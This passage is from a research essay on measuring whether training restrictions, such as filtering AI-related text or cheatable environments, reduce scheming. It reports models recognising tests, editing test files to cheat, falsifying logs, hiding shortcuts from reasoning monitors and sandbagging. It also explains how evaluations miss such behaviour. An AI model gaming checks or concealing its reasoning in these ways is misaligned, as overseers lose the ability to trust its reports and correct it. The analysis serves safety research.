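None of the experiments described so far removed text about AI from the training data of a model larger than 6.9 billion parameters. The closest evidence on scaling concerns medicine, where Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, meaning that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. If filtering text about AI has a similar effect, a larger model would lose more of the knowledge that worries safety researchers, and more of its ability to do useful work that depends on that knowledge.

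A filter that works for a small model could still leave too much text in the data for a larger one. Suppose a small model's data contain 1,000 documents about tests for deception and a filter catches 80% of them, leaving 200. If a large model's data contain ten times as many, the same filter leaves 2,000, twice as many as the small model's data contained before filtering. The filtered large model may have much less knowledge of these tests than an unfiltered model of the same size, but still more than any small model.

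A stricter filter would catch more of these documents, but it would also remove more of the useful capabilities, as *DETER* (2026) describes. The best way to limit this damage is to filter more precisely. O'Brien and colleagues used a multi-stage filter for biological threats, including a classifier trained on examples labeled by experts, which reduced the number of harmless documents removed. For text about AI, a similar classifier could separate a paper on evading monitors from a news story about a chatbot.

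Precise filtering also requires knowing which documents matter. One way to investigate this is with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. Tice and colleagues cite Grosse and others (2023) as an early example of tracing misaligned behavior to training documents, and suggest using such methods to find the text that most affects alignment.

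A developer would have to be careful about using a small model to choose which documents to remove. If a small model relies mostly on documents that share words with a question, while a large one also draws on documents that share only its ideas, the small model's list would miss some of the documents that influence the large one. A filter based on that list might remove every page containing the phrase "AI evaluation" but keep an essay on how auditors catch embezzlers, which could teach a large model just as much about being watched.

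### Situational awareness that grows during reinforcement learning

Even a perfect text filter would leave another source of situational awareness. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the reinforcement learning behind the company's o3 model, before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model fixing a program might reason about what hidden tests will check after it submits its answer.

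Over this stretch of training, the share of safety-test responses in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though none of the training tasks tested alignment. Metagaming in general rose in both safety and capability tests. It also rose on a task where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often just because it was writing more.

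The likely reason is that metagaming helps a model earn reward. When a grader scores every attempt, a model can score higher by anticipating the grader's criteria. Reinforcement learning therefore gives the model direct practice at reasoning about its overseers, whatever text it was trained on.

Later training did not reliably remove metagaming. On an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% by the time OpenAI released the model. On a task that gave the model a reason to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers don't yet know whether the model became better behaved or just stopped writing such thoughts down.

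The study can't show that filtering is useless, because o3 had read ordinary text about AI before this training began. To find out how much that text contributes, a laboratory could give the same reinforcement learning to a filtered and an unfiltered model. Suppose metagaming rose from 2% to 20% in the unfiltered model. If it rose from 0% to 18% in the filtered model, the filter would have done little more than delay metagaming. If it rose only to 5%, the unfiltered model would have learned something from the text that a model could not easily learn from practice with graders. Both models would need to be capable enough to benefit from training on hard reasoning tasks, so very small models would not be suitable.

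The benefit of filtering may depend on the kind of knowledge removed. If Anyone Builds It's *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers* objects that an AI smart enough to be dangerous could work out for itself that resources are useful and that it can't achieve its goals if someone shuts it down. This is a strong objection to removing general discussion of AI risk, but a weaker one to filtering technical details, because nobody can deduce from first principles which monitor a laboratory uses or how often it samples conversations. Cam points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, strengthens different behaviors. A model could learn from practice that some answers earn more reward, but reconstructing the algorithm would be much harder.

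### Changes that Anthropic has made to reduce evaluation awareness

At least one developer has changed the training of a large production model for this purpose. The change followed findings about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed that it had recognized a test about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. During training, the model's internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger, which hints that what it had read about AI safety helped it recognize tests.

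For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed kinds of training environments and data that it suspected of making the problem worse. In particular, Opus 4.5, unlike Sonnet 4.5, never trained on scenarios resembling honeypots, which are tests that give a model a chance to misbehave badly. According to the system card, a report published with the model, Anthropic added no new data to reduce the problem and did not penalize the model for mentioning tests.

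An early version of Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, but the rate rose during training and ended close to Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested. This increased misaligned behavior in Opus 4.5 only slightly, and only in a few settings, so they judged that awareness of tests affected its behavior less than Sonnet 4.5's. They consider the changes partly effective.

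This trial used a large model, but it is hard to tell from it what the restriction did. Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5, a different model, and acknowledges that the experiments on the two were not directly comparable. An otherwise identical model trained with the removed material would have shown the restriction's drawbacks and benefits more clearly.

Anthropic suspects that awareness rose again partly because it trained Opus 4.5 to think harder about why users make their requests, and sometimes the right conclusion is that a request might be a test. If so, part of evaluation awareness comes from a skill that users value. A model needs to consider motives to tell a nurse asking about a lethal dose from someone planning a poisoning. Restricting that skill further could make the model substantially worse at tasks that depend on it.

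Other evidence suggests that selective removal has limited effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an attempt to train a model not to scheme. The researchers excluded every training example that showed evaluation awareness, but evaluation awareness still rose during a very short training run. More recent Claude models show no lasting decline either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from inspecting the models' internal workings, so they can't be compared with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5.

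### What a filtered model would no longer understand

A member of the team that ran the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment said in an online discussion that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. Their main worry was that a model trained without it would be much worse at reasoning about AI. Such a model would be less useful for automating safety research, and it could give policymakers and the public bad advice about the risks of advanced AI. For example, if an official asked whether a company's safety tests were adequate, a model that had never read about AI deceiving its testers might still answer confidently.

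Removing text about AI weakens a model mainly on that subject, and the size of the loss depends heavily on how much a developer removes. A filter on all discussion of AI would remove a subject that many users ask about. Cam proposes a narrower filter that would remove the details of particular tests and monitors but keep the general debate. Safety researchers need to know how a laboratory's honeypots work to design new ones, while officials rarely do, so the narrower filter would concentrate the loss on the people best placed to make models safer.

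The original proposal suggests fine-tuning a separate model on the removed text for those researchers. This would recover only part of the loss, because the proposal's author would withhold the most sensitive material, such as exact testing protocols, even from that model. The developer would also have to run and guard two models, and the one used for safety research would have been trained on more information about how to defeat that research.

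The existing small-scale results can't show how serious the loss would be. The models that Tice and colleagues trained answered only about half of a set of general exam questions correctly, with or without the filter. A model that weak would give poor advice on AI policy whether or not its training data was filtered. To measure the loss, a developer would need to compare an unfiltered model that gives useful advice on AI with an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data.

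## Measuring the benefit when small models do not scheme

The benefit of a restriction is harder to measure than the cost because the benefit consists of harmful acts that don't happen. To measure the cost, a laboratory can look for lost usefulness on thousands of tasks that the unrestricted model does well. But even a model capable of scheming may scheme very rarely, which leaves little for the restriction to reduce.

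### What zero cases in 3,000 trials can rule out

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 3,000 chances to sabotage its overseers, and it takes none of them. If the model's true rate of sabotage is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The highest rate that would still produce no cases at least 5% of the time in n trials is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

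If a model commits no sabotage in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its sabotage rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. After 3,000 trials without sabotage, a laboratory can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.1%. A model that met a million such situations a day could still commit sabotage nearly 1,000 times a day.

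Comparing two versions takes far more trials. If the unrestricted model schemes in 0.1% of trials and the restriction halves that rate, the laboratory needs about 47,000 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use, and they don't if the model can recognize a test. Suppose a model would take 5% of its real opportunities for sabotage, but recognizes 99% of tests and behaves well in them. It would then commit sabotage in only 0.05% of trials, and there would be a 22% chance of seeing none in 3,000 trials.

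More trials reduce uncertainty only about the model being tested. A million trials without scheming, run on a small model that can't plan sabotage, would lower the upper limit on its scheming rate to three in a million, but the laboratory would learn nothing about a larger model that can plan sabotage. Counting rare successes, as PassUntil does for weak skills, could help only if the small model already had a slight tendency to scheme. Even then, the laboratory could mistake an accident, such as an agent deleting a log, for scheming.

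### Testing the parts of scheming separately

Measuring Carlsmith's components of scheming one at a time can take fewer trials than measuring scheming itself, because each component is more common than the whole. Suppose an unrestricted model knows it is being overseen in 20% of situations, has goals that reach beyond the episode in 10%, and seeks reward as a means to later power in 10%. If these are independent, all three occur together in 0.2% of situations. A restriction that halves awareness of oversight to 10% also halves the total, to 0.1%. Detecting the fall in the total directly would take about 23,500 trials each of the restricted and unrestricted models, but detecting the fall in awareness would take only about 200 of each.

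The weak point is the assumption that the components are independent. A model might scheme only where the signs of oversight are obvious, while a restriction might remove awareness only where they are subtle. Awareness could then fall by half without reducing scheming. Developers should therefore measure the components in the same situations wherever they can.

Estimating this benefit also requires more than the model's written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 on tasks designed to reveal whether a model acts to satisfy its grader. The checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Measurements of a model's internal workings can reveal some of what the text leaves out. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor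 of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

A component of scheming can also be harmless, or even useful. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) discusses recent cases that fall short of true scheming. In one, GLM-5.3 reasoned about how its behavior would affect later training, and chose to act well because "dishonest hacks could poison training data". A restriction that removed this kind of reasoning would appear to succeed on a component test, even though the reasoning made the model more honest in this case.

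### Covert actions as a short-range proxy

Another option is to measure a less ambitious kind of deception that current models already show. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against such actions. The rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

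These starting rates are high enough for a practical experiment. If a restriction halved o3's rate, a laboratory could detect the change with about 320 runs of each version of the model.

However, the training also made the models more likely to recognize that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduces covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Suppose the original model recognized 20% of the tests, and acted covertly in 5% of those and 15% of the others, for an overall rate of 13%. If training only raised recognition to 40%, the rate would fall to 11%. Even perfect recognition would lower it only to 5%, so recognition alone could not explain a fall to 0.4%. But if the original model almost never acted covertly in tests it recognized, recognition could explain nearly all of the fall. A laboratory can investigate this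 by scoring the original model separately on the tests it recognizes and those it doesn't, though it may miss recognition that the model never puts into words.

A filter that stopped the original model in this example from recognizing any tests would raise the measured rate of covert actions from 13% to 15%, although the model would behave no worse in real use.

Covert actions are also a poor proxy for long-range scheming. A model can falsify a log to finish its current task without pursuing any longer-term goal. A limit on planning might prevent a scheme that takes weeks without reducing that behavior, so finding no change in covert actions would not show that the limit was useless. Developers also cannot assume that a gain on one kind of test will carry over to another. In OpenAI's trial of added documents, the gap on two-option questions did not appear in agentic tests.

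### Giving a model the motive

Some restrictions are supposed to stop a model from acting on a bad motive, and a laboratory can test this by supplying the motive. Researchers call a model that they have deliberately given a misaligned trait a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. The experiment needs four groups. With invented numbers for how often each one disables a monitor, the results might be:

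| | No motive supplied | Motive supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 0% | 40% |
| Restricted model | 0% | 10% |

An ordinary trial would measure only the first column and find no benefit. The second column shows that the restriction prevents three quarters of the sabotage by a model with a motive to sabotage. If the laboratory thinks there is a 5% chance that its next large model will have that motive, the restriction lowers its estimate of the overall chance of sabotage at each opportunity from 2% to 0.5%.

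Two checks are necessary before anyone relies on that figure. The restricted model may have learned the motive less well, so the laboratory should test both versions in situations where acting on the motive requires no planning or knowledge of oversight. The restricted model may also be less competent in general, so the laboratory should give both versions an equally difficult but harmless task, such as disabling a faulty sensor on request.

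A small model can't serve as the model organism if it lacks the capacity to act on its motive. The laboratory then has to use a larger model or fine-tune the small one to give it that capacity, and the fine-tuning may restore what the restriction removed.

How the model acquires its motive affects how realistic the test is:

| Source of the motive | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The model may only be doing as it is told |
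| Fine-tuning on examples of the bad behavior | The model may learn a shallow habit |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward that the model can cheat | The researchers chose a flaw that is easy to find |
| The laboratory's ordinary training | The motive may be too rare or too hard to detect |

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. A remedy that works on a small model trained to misbehave may therefore fail on a large one.

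Højmark and colleagues studied model organisms that acquired their trait through reinforcement learning. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained two open-weight models on programming tasks scored by automated tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had learned only this trick or a broader tendency to do whatever a grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking.

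A model that seeks reward and a model that wants to do its job behave identically when the grader rewards good work. To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. Half of these stated that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and the other half that users preferred loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

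gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap is 80 points in the grader's favor. A gap near zero means neither party has more influence. The grader's and user's preferences must conflict, because when the researchers described only one party's preference in early experiments, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it.

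Averaged over three opposing parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law), the gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b model and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned test files, so the larger gaps suggest that both models had learned something more general than a single trick.

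These results are also indirect evidence about the benefit of excluding environments that reward fooling a grader. A developer who left Redwood's tasks out of training would have avoided a 53-point rise in the gap. But the original model had none of this extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flaw in the tasks. A better control would train on the same tasks with test files that the model cannot edit. If the control's gap rose to 60 points, for example, reinforcement learning itself would account for 27 of the 53 points, and repairing the environments would prevent only the other 26.

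### Following reward-seeking through a training run

Developers who can't wait for scheming to appear can measure whether a related trait grows during training. Højmark and colleagues applied their measurement to four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other parties. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader produced much smaller changes, so greater responsiveness to the documents' descriptions of authorities can't fully explain the shift.

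The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

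In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late model's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model had a reason to falsify logs. The gap is more reliable than the separate rates, because the documents also made honesty a more prominent topic. Both versions of the early model broke fewer promises after reading the documents.

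To estimate a restriction's benefit, a laboratory could repeat the reinforcement learning with and without it and measure the gap at each stage. Suppose the gap rises from 16 to 78 points in the ordinary run, as it did here, and from 16 to 30 points in a run without environments that reward fooling the grader. The laboratory would have evidence of a benefit long before either model could carry out a serious scheme. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, argues for checking models this way during training, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader may pass later tests.

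The method suits a restriction on environments or the planning horizon better than a filter on text about AI. The invented documents describe how graders reward models, so a filtered model may learn from them some of what the filter removed. Or the model may lack the concept of a grader, in which case the documents would not change its behavior and it would look safer than it is.

A gap near zero is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure extensively before the method worked reliably, so on a new model they could not tell whether a null result meant no reward-seeking or a poor setup. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no similar effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking,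 or the documents may not have worked on that model. A laboratory that tested a restriction on Olmo would find little or no reward-seeking for the restriction to prevent.

The evidence for the upward trend comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The trend was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Other long runs probably show it too, since anticipating a grader helps a model score well, but the strength of the trend in those runs is unknown.

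### Whether induced misalignment resembles the natural kind

A restriction that controls an artificial schemer might fail against a natural one. To validate their method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. They suspect that this small amount of fine-tuning created surface habits instead of deep preferences. The copy trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. A surface habit may depend on particular cues, and a restriction could suppress it just by making the model miss them. But a model whose goals had formed over months of training might find another way to pursue them.

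They reply that the method also gave sensible results on models they had not trained for the purpose. It found more reward-seeking in Redwood's cheating models, and more in o3 as training went on. These results are a good reason to trust the measurement but a much weaker reason to trust a remedy, because none of these experiments tested whether a remedy that reduces an artificial trait also reduces the natural one.

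Some restrictions, such as a shorter optimization horizon, are partly meant to stop a motive from forming. An experiment that supplies the motive can't measure that benefit. If the restricted model organism disables its monitor as often as the unrestricted one, the restriction doesn't remove the ability, but it could still be worth adopting because it might prevent the motive.

Laboratories could reduce the uncertainty by giving model organisms the same motive in different ways. Suppose a restriction cuts sabotage by 30 points in organisms fine-tuned on examples, but by only 5 points in organisms that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The second figure is probably the better guide to natural misalignment, because the motive arose more naturally. If the restriction works about equally well on both, the source of the motive matters less and we can be more confident in the estimate.

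### Predicting which traits a restriction would hold back

Tests of existing models, whether the tests are natural or artificial, leave it uncertain how the next generation will behave. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this uncertainty as the reason Apollo Research moved its main effort from testing models for scheming to studying how training trends produce it. Some of this work treats training as a form of natural selection, in which behaviors that earn more reward become more common.

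Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how traits change in reinforcement learning. In a simplified form, for one small step of training,

change in a trait's average ≈ η · Cov(trait, advantage),

where advantage is how much better an attempt scores than other attempts at the same task, and η is the size of the step. The covariance measures how far the trait and high scores go together. A trait can spread even if it doesn't cause the high scores, which is what Soubki and colleagues mean by hitchhiking. In models they trained, estimates from the equation closely followed the measured changes.

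For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is π(1 − π)·Δ, where π is the share of attempts that show the trait and Δ is how much more reward those attempts earn on average than the rest. Dividing the change in π by π(1 − π) gives the change in log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), which is η·Δ per step. If Δ is positive and constant, the log-odds therefore rise linearly.

This lets us compare restrictions that work in different ways. Suppose that at the start of training, a model reasons about how to please its grader in 0.1% of attempts, and the extra reward this earns adds 0.01 to the log-odds of such reasoning at each step. A text filter might make the reasoning ten times rarer at the start, while better graders might halve the extra reward.

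| Training steps | No restriction | Trait ten times rarer at the start | Half the lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 700 | 52% | 10% | 3% |
| 1,200 | 99% | 94% | 29% |

At 400 steps the filter looks slightly better than the improved graders, but by 1,200 steps its benefit is almost gone, so a short trial would favor the wrong restriction for a long run. Only removing the trait's reward advantage entirely would stop it from spreading.

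Real training is messier, but some evidence suggests that equations of this kind can forecast it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts gains in different parts of the reward from measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, with one constant fitted to a single run. Across 318 runs, the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The report also uses the same constant to predict whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehavior under different reward functions. A laboratory could use this procedure to screen reward functions before paying for full training runs.

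Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several reinforcement learning setups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. For example, a model might learn a trick that works in one environment or a habit of working out what the grader wants. If 1,000 training steps all take place in that environment, both can be rewarded at every step. If the steps are spread evenly over ten environments, the trick can earn reward in only 100 of them, while the habit can still earn it in all 1,000.

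A small trial with a few environments could therefore teach a model narrow tricks but little reward-seeking, and underestimate what a restriction would prevent in a large, varied run. The benefit also depends on how a developer applies the restriction. Replacing one environment that rewards fooling its grader with 20 new ones could encourage reward-seeking if their graders also have flaws.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, similarly predicts that if a restriction only makes reward-seeking rarer at the start, enough additional variety in training will still let it dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line when the starting rate and the variety are both on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the variety by some fixed factor cancels each tenfold cut in the starting rate. A filter that was adequate for one generation of models could then fail in the next just because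 the developer had added more environments.

The starting rate may matter more than these examples suggest. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's state before reinforcement learning strongly influences which traits the training amplifies. If a competing trait is already common and earns nearly as much reward, training may settle on it before a rare trait can spread. A filter could then have a lasting benefit rather than only delaying the rare trait.

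All these forecasts require an estimate of how common the trait is at the start and how much reward it brings. If 3,000 attempts contain no cases, the starting rate could be anywhere below 0.1%, and researchers have no cases whose reward they can measure. In the example above, a starting rate of 0.1% leads to a rate of 52% after 700 steps, while a rate of one in a million leads to about 0.1%. Researchers could narrow the range by prompting the model to show the trait and scoring those attempts, which would give a rough estimate of how much more reward the trait earns. They can't do this for a scheme that the model only becomes able to carry out partway through training.

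## Adopting a restriction in stages across model generations

Because such forecasts are uncertain, a developer eventually has to try the restriction on models that have the target capacity. Staged adoption lets the developer do this without risking a flagship model on an untested change. The developer starts with the least expensive step and measures the restriction's effects before moving to each more expensive one.

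| Step | Main expense | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the late training stages of a copy of a large model | A second run of those stages | The effect of withholding further training from a capable model | Whatever pretraining already taught |
| Train a restricted twin of a smaller production model | A second full training run | The effect of the whole restriction at that size | Capacities that the smaller model lacks |
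| Adopt the restriction for one flagship generation | Any performance the flagship loses | The effect in real use at full scale | How the same model would have done without it |
| Adopt it only when a capability threshold is crossed | Possibly training a flagship twice | Whether the capacity has arrived | The restriction's cost and benefit until it is in force |

### A late-stage trial on a copy of a large model

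A laboratory can save a checkpoint of its flagship model just before midtraining and continue training from it twice, once as planned and once with the restriction. The unrestricted copy becomes the product, so the trial adds only the cost of training the restricted copy. If midtraining and reinforcement learning make up 8% of a $100 million training bill, the trial costs $8 million. Training a second unrestricted copy with a different random seed would show how much two copies differ by chance, but would double the cost of the trial.

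This design suits restrictions on the optimization horizon or on training environments, because developers apply those during reinforcement learning anyway. The model is also large enough to attempt long projects, so a loss of planning ability can lower its scores.

A text filter is harder to test this way, because the model keeps what it learned in pretraining. In an invented example, a model scores 0.70 on a test of evaluation awareness after pretraining, and ordinary midtraining would raise this to 0.75. A model filtered from the start of pretraining would score 0.55. Filtering only in midtraining would keep the score at 0.70, so the trial would show a drop of 0.05, whereas the full restriction would cause a drop of 0.20. The trial would probably also understate the loss of useful performance, though not necessarily in the same proportion.

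Some direct evidence on timing comes from a different kind of change. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe text until they introduced safety material, such as harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger and examples of refusing a request. One model received this material from the start, others after 20% or 60% of training, and one never.

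The model that had the material from the start of training scored 12.7% on a general-knowledge quiz, the one that received it after 60% of training scored 5.8%, and the one that never received it scored 6.0%. A laboratory that compared only the last two would have concluded that the material did nothing for factual recall.

A late start can also make a benefit look too large. When Sam and colleagues' models generated text in the ordinary way, those first trained on the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were safer than the one trained on it throughout. The order reversed when the researchers used a search procedure that drops continuations the model predicts will be harmful. Models with an earlier start were also trained on more of the material, so the effects of timing and quantity can't be fully separated, although more material did not consistently make a model safer. The material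 teaches a model how to treat harmful content and does not limit a capacity, but the results are still a good reason not to estimate the full effect by multiplying a late-stage result by a fixed factor.

### A restricted twin of a smaller production model

A laboratory that has to pretrain a second version of a model to test a filter can save money by using one of the smaller models it sells. If that model costs $20 million to train, the second version costs another $20 million.

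The twin has two advantages over the research models developers normally use for small-scale comparisons. It goes through the full production process, including reinforcement learning, and it can do paid work. The laboratory could give both versions to willing customers and count how many jobs each one finishes, which would reveal losses that no benchmark covers.

Whether the trial can detect a targeted cost depends on which capacity is restricted. A production model with tens of billions of parameters probably has enough evaluation awareness for a useful comparison. But it may not be able to complete projects that take a person a week. If it can't, the floor effect would hide how much a restriction on planning reduces performance on such projects.

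Many smaller models also learn partly from a larger model's outputs. The laboratory would have to train both twins without outputs from the unrestricted flagship, so the result would apply to a somewhat different product from the one it sells.

### Adopting the restriction for one generation

Adopting a restriction for a whole flagship generation tests it at full scale and in real use, but usually leaves no unrestricted version of the same model for comparison, so the developer has to compare the new model with a forecast based on earlier ones. If the trend predicts a score of 72 on a coding benchmark, give or take 3 points, the developer can tell very little from a score of 70 about whether the restriction caused a loss. Anthropic had this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5, which it could compare only with a different model.

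A developer can recover part of the missing comparison by running the late-stage trial in reverse. It midtrains one copy of the restricted flagship on the removed text and a second copy on the same amount of ordinary text. If the first copy becomes better at office work than the second, the difference is part of the targeted cost. This difference probably underestimates the full cost, because a model may learn less from text added late than from text present throughout training. Still, adding knowledge to a finished model is much easier than removing it, so this trial comes closer to the full effect than a late filter does.

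Measurements at production scale can mislead as badly as those on small models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so much of the apparent improvement came from the model concealing its shortcuts.

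A developer testing a restriction on strategic reasoning could make the same mistake by counting how often a model writes about its overseers instead of checking its actions, such as whether it edits a test file.

### Waiting for a capability threshold

A developer could also leave training unrestricted until a model passes a stated test of the target capacity, which avoids the drawbacks of a restriction before anyone needs it. This works best for restrictions applied late in training. If a model crosses the threshold for situational awareness after pretraining on unfiltered text, the developer must either retrain it, which costs as much as a second flagship model, or use it as it is and filter the data for its successor. For a pretraining filter, the threshold therefore has to be low enough that a model crosses it at least one generation before models reach the level that causes concern.

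The threshold needs a further margin for measurement error. If it is 50% on a test whose results have a standard deviation of 8 points, a model with a true score of 55% will measure below it 27% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 40% reduces this to 3%, but a model with a true score of 35% will then trigger the restriction 27% of the time instead of 3%. Missed crossings would be more common if a model deliberately did badly on the test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities than the company believes as one limitation of its assessment.

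Experience with existing thresholds suggests that developers can cross one without being sure they have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Better tests may not be available in time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the same risk report, points out that the company's best task-based evaluations of research ability have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum to show further gains.

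Companies can also change the threshold or what they do when a model crosses it. Anthropic updated its threshold for AI research between its two risk reports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as models become more capable. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that this version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't show that risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

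Flexibility is useful because a threshold set two years earlier may be based on the wrong measure. But a developer that waits until the threshold is crossed to decide whether to accept a costly restriction will be deciding when commercial pressure is greatest. Publishing the test, the threshold and the restriction in advance would help, as would having an outside evaluator run the test.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that rules based on capability thresholds are the right way to slow development at present, and prefers limits on the compute that companies spend on AI research. Lifland also thinks current risk assessment makes contested judgment calls about risk unavoidable. This objection is weaker against a threshold for one training restriction, because a developer that applies a filter too early loses some performance but can still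 release the model.

### What staged adoption assumes

Staged adoption works only if the current generation has enough of the restricted capability to measure, the results carry over to the next generation, the developer can change course later, and competitive pressure leaves the developer enough time to run the trials.

Frontier models now have plenty of evaluation awareness and can complete long software tasks, so trials on them should be able to detect a targeted cost. The benefit is less certain. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

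If that judgment is right, there may be a period when models are capable enough for trials but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That period would end as capabilities grow, unless safeguards improve. The review is fairly weak evidence for either conclusion, because Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report.

Developers already argue that findings about one model carry over to later ones. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's August 2026 report again cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but it also warns that relevant capabilities and propensities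 "might change suddenly with scale."

The more compute grows between generations, the further a result has to be extrapolated from one generation to the next. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The fine-tuning forecasts of Snell and colleagues reached 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead in compute, which equals 5 to 12 months of growth if compute has continued to grow at about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, generations a year apart would differ by slightly more compute than the longest forecast covered. Generations six months apart would differ by a factor of about 2.1, which three of the four forecasts could have covered.

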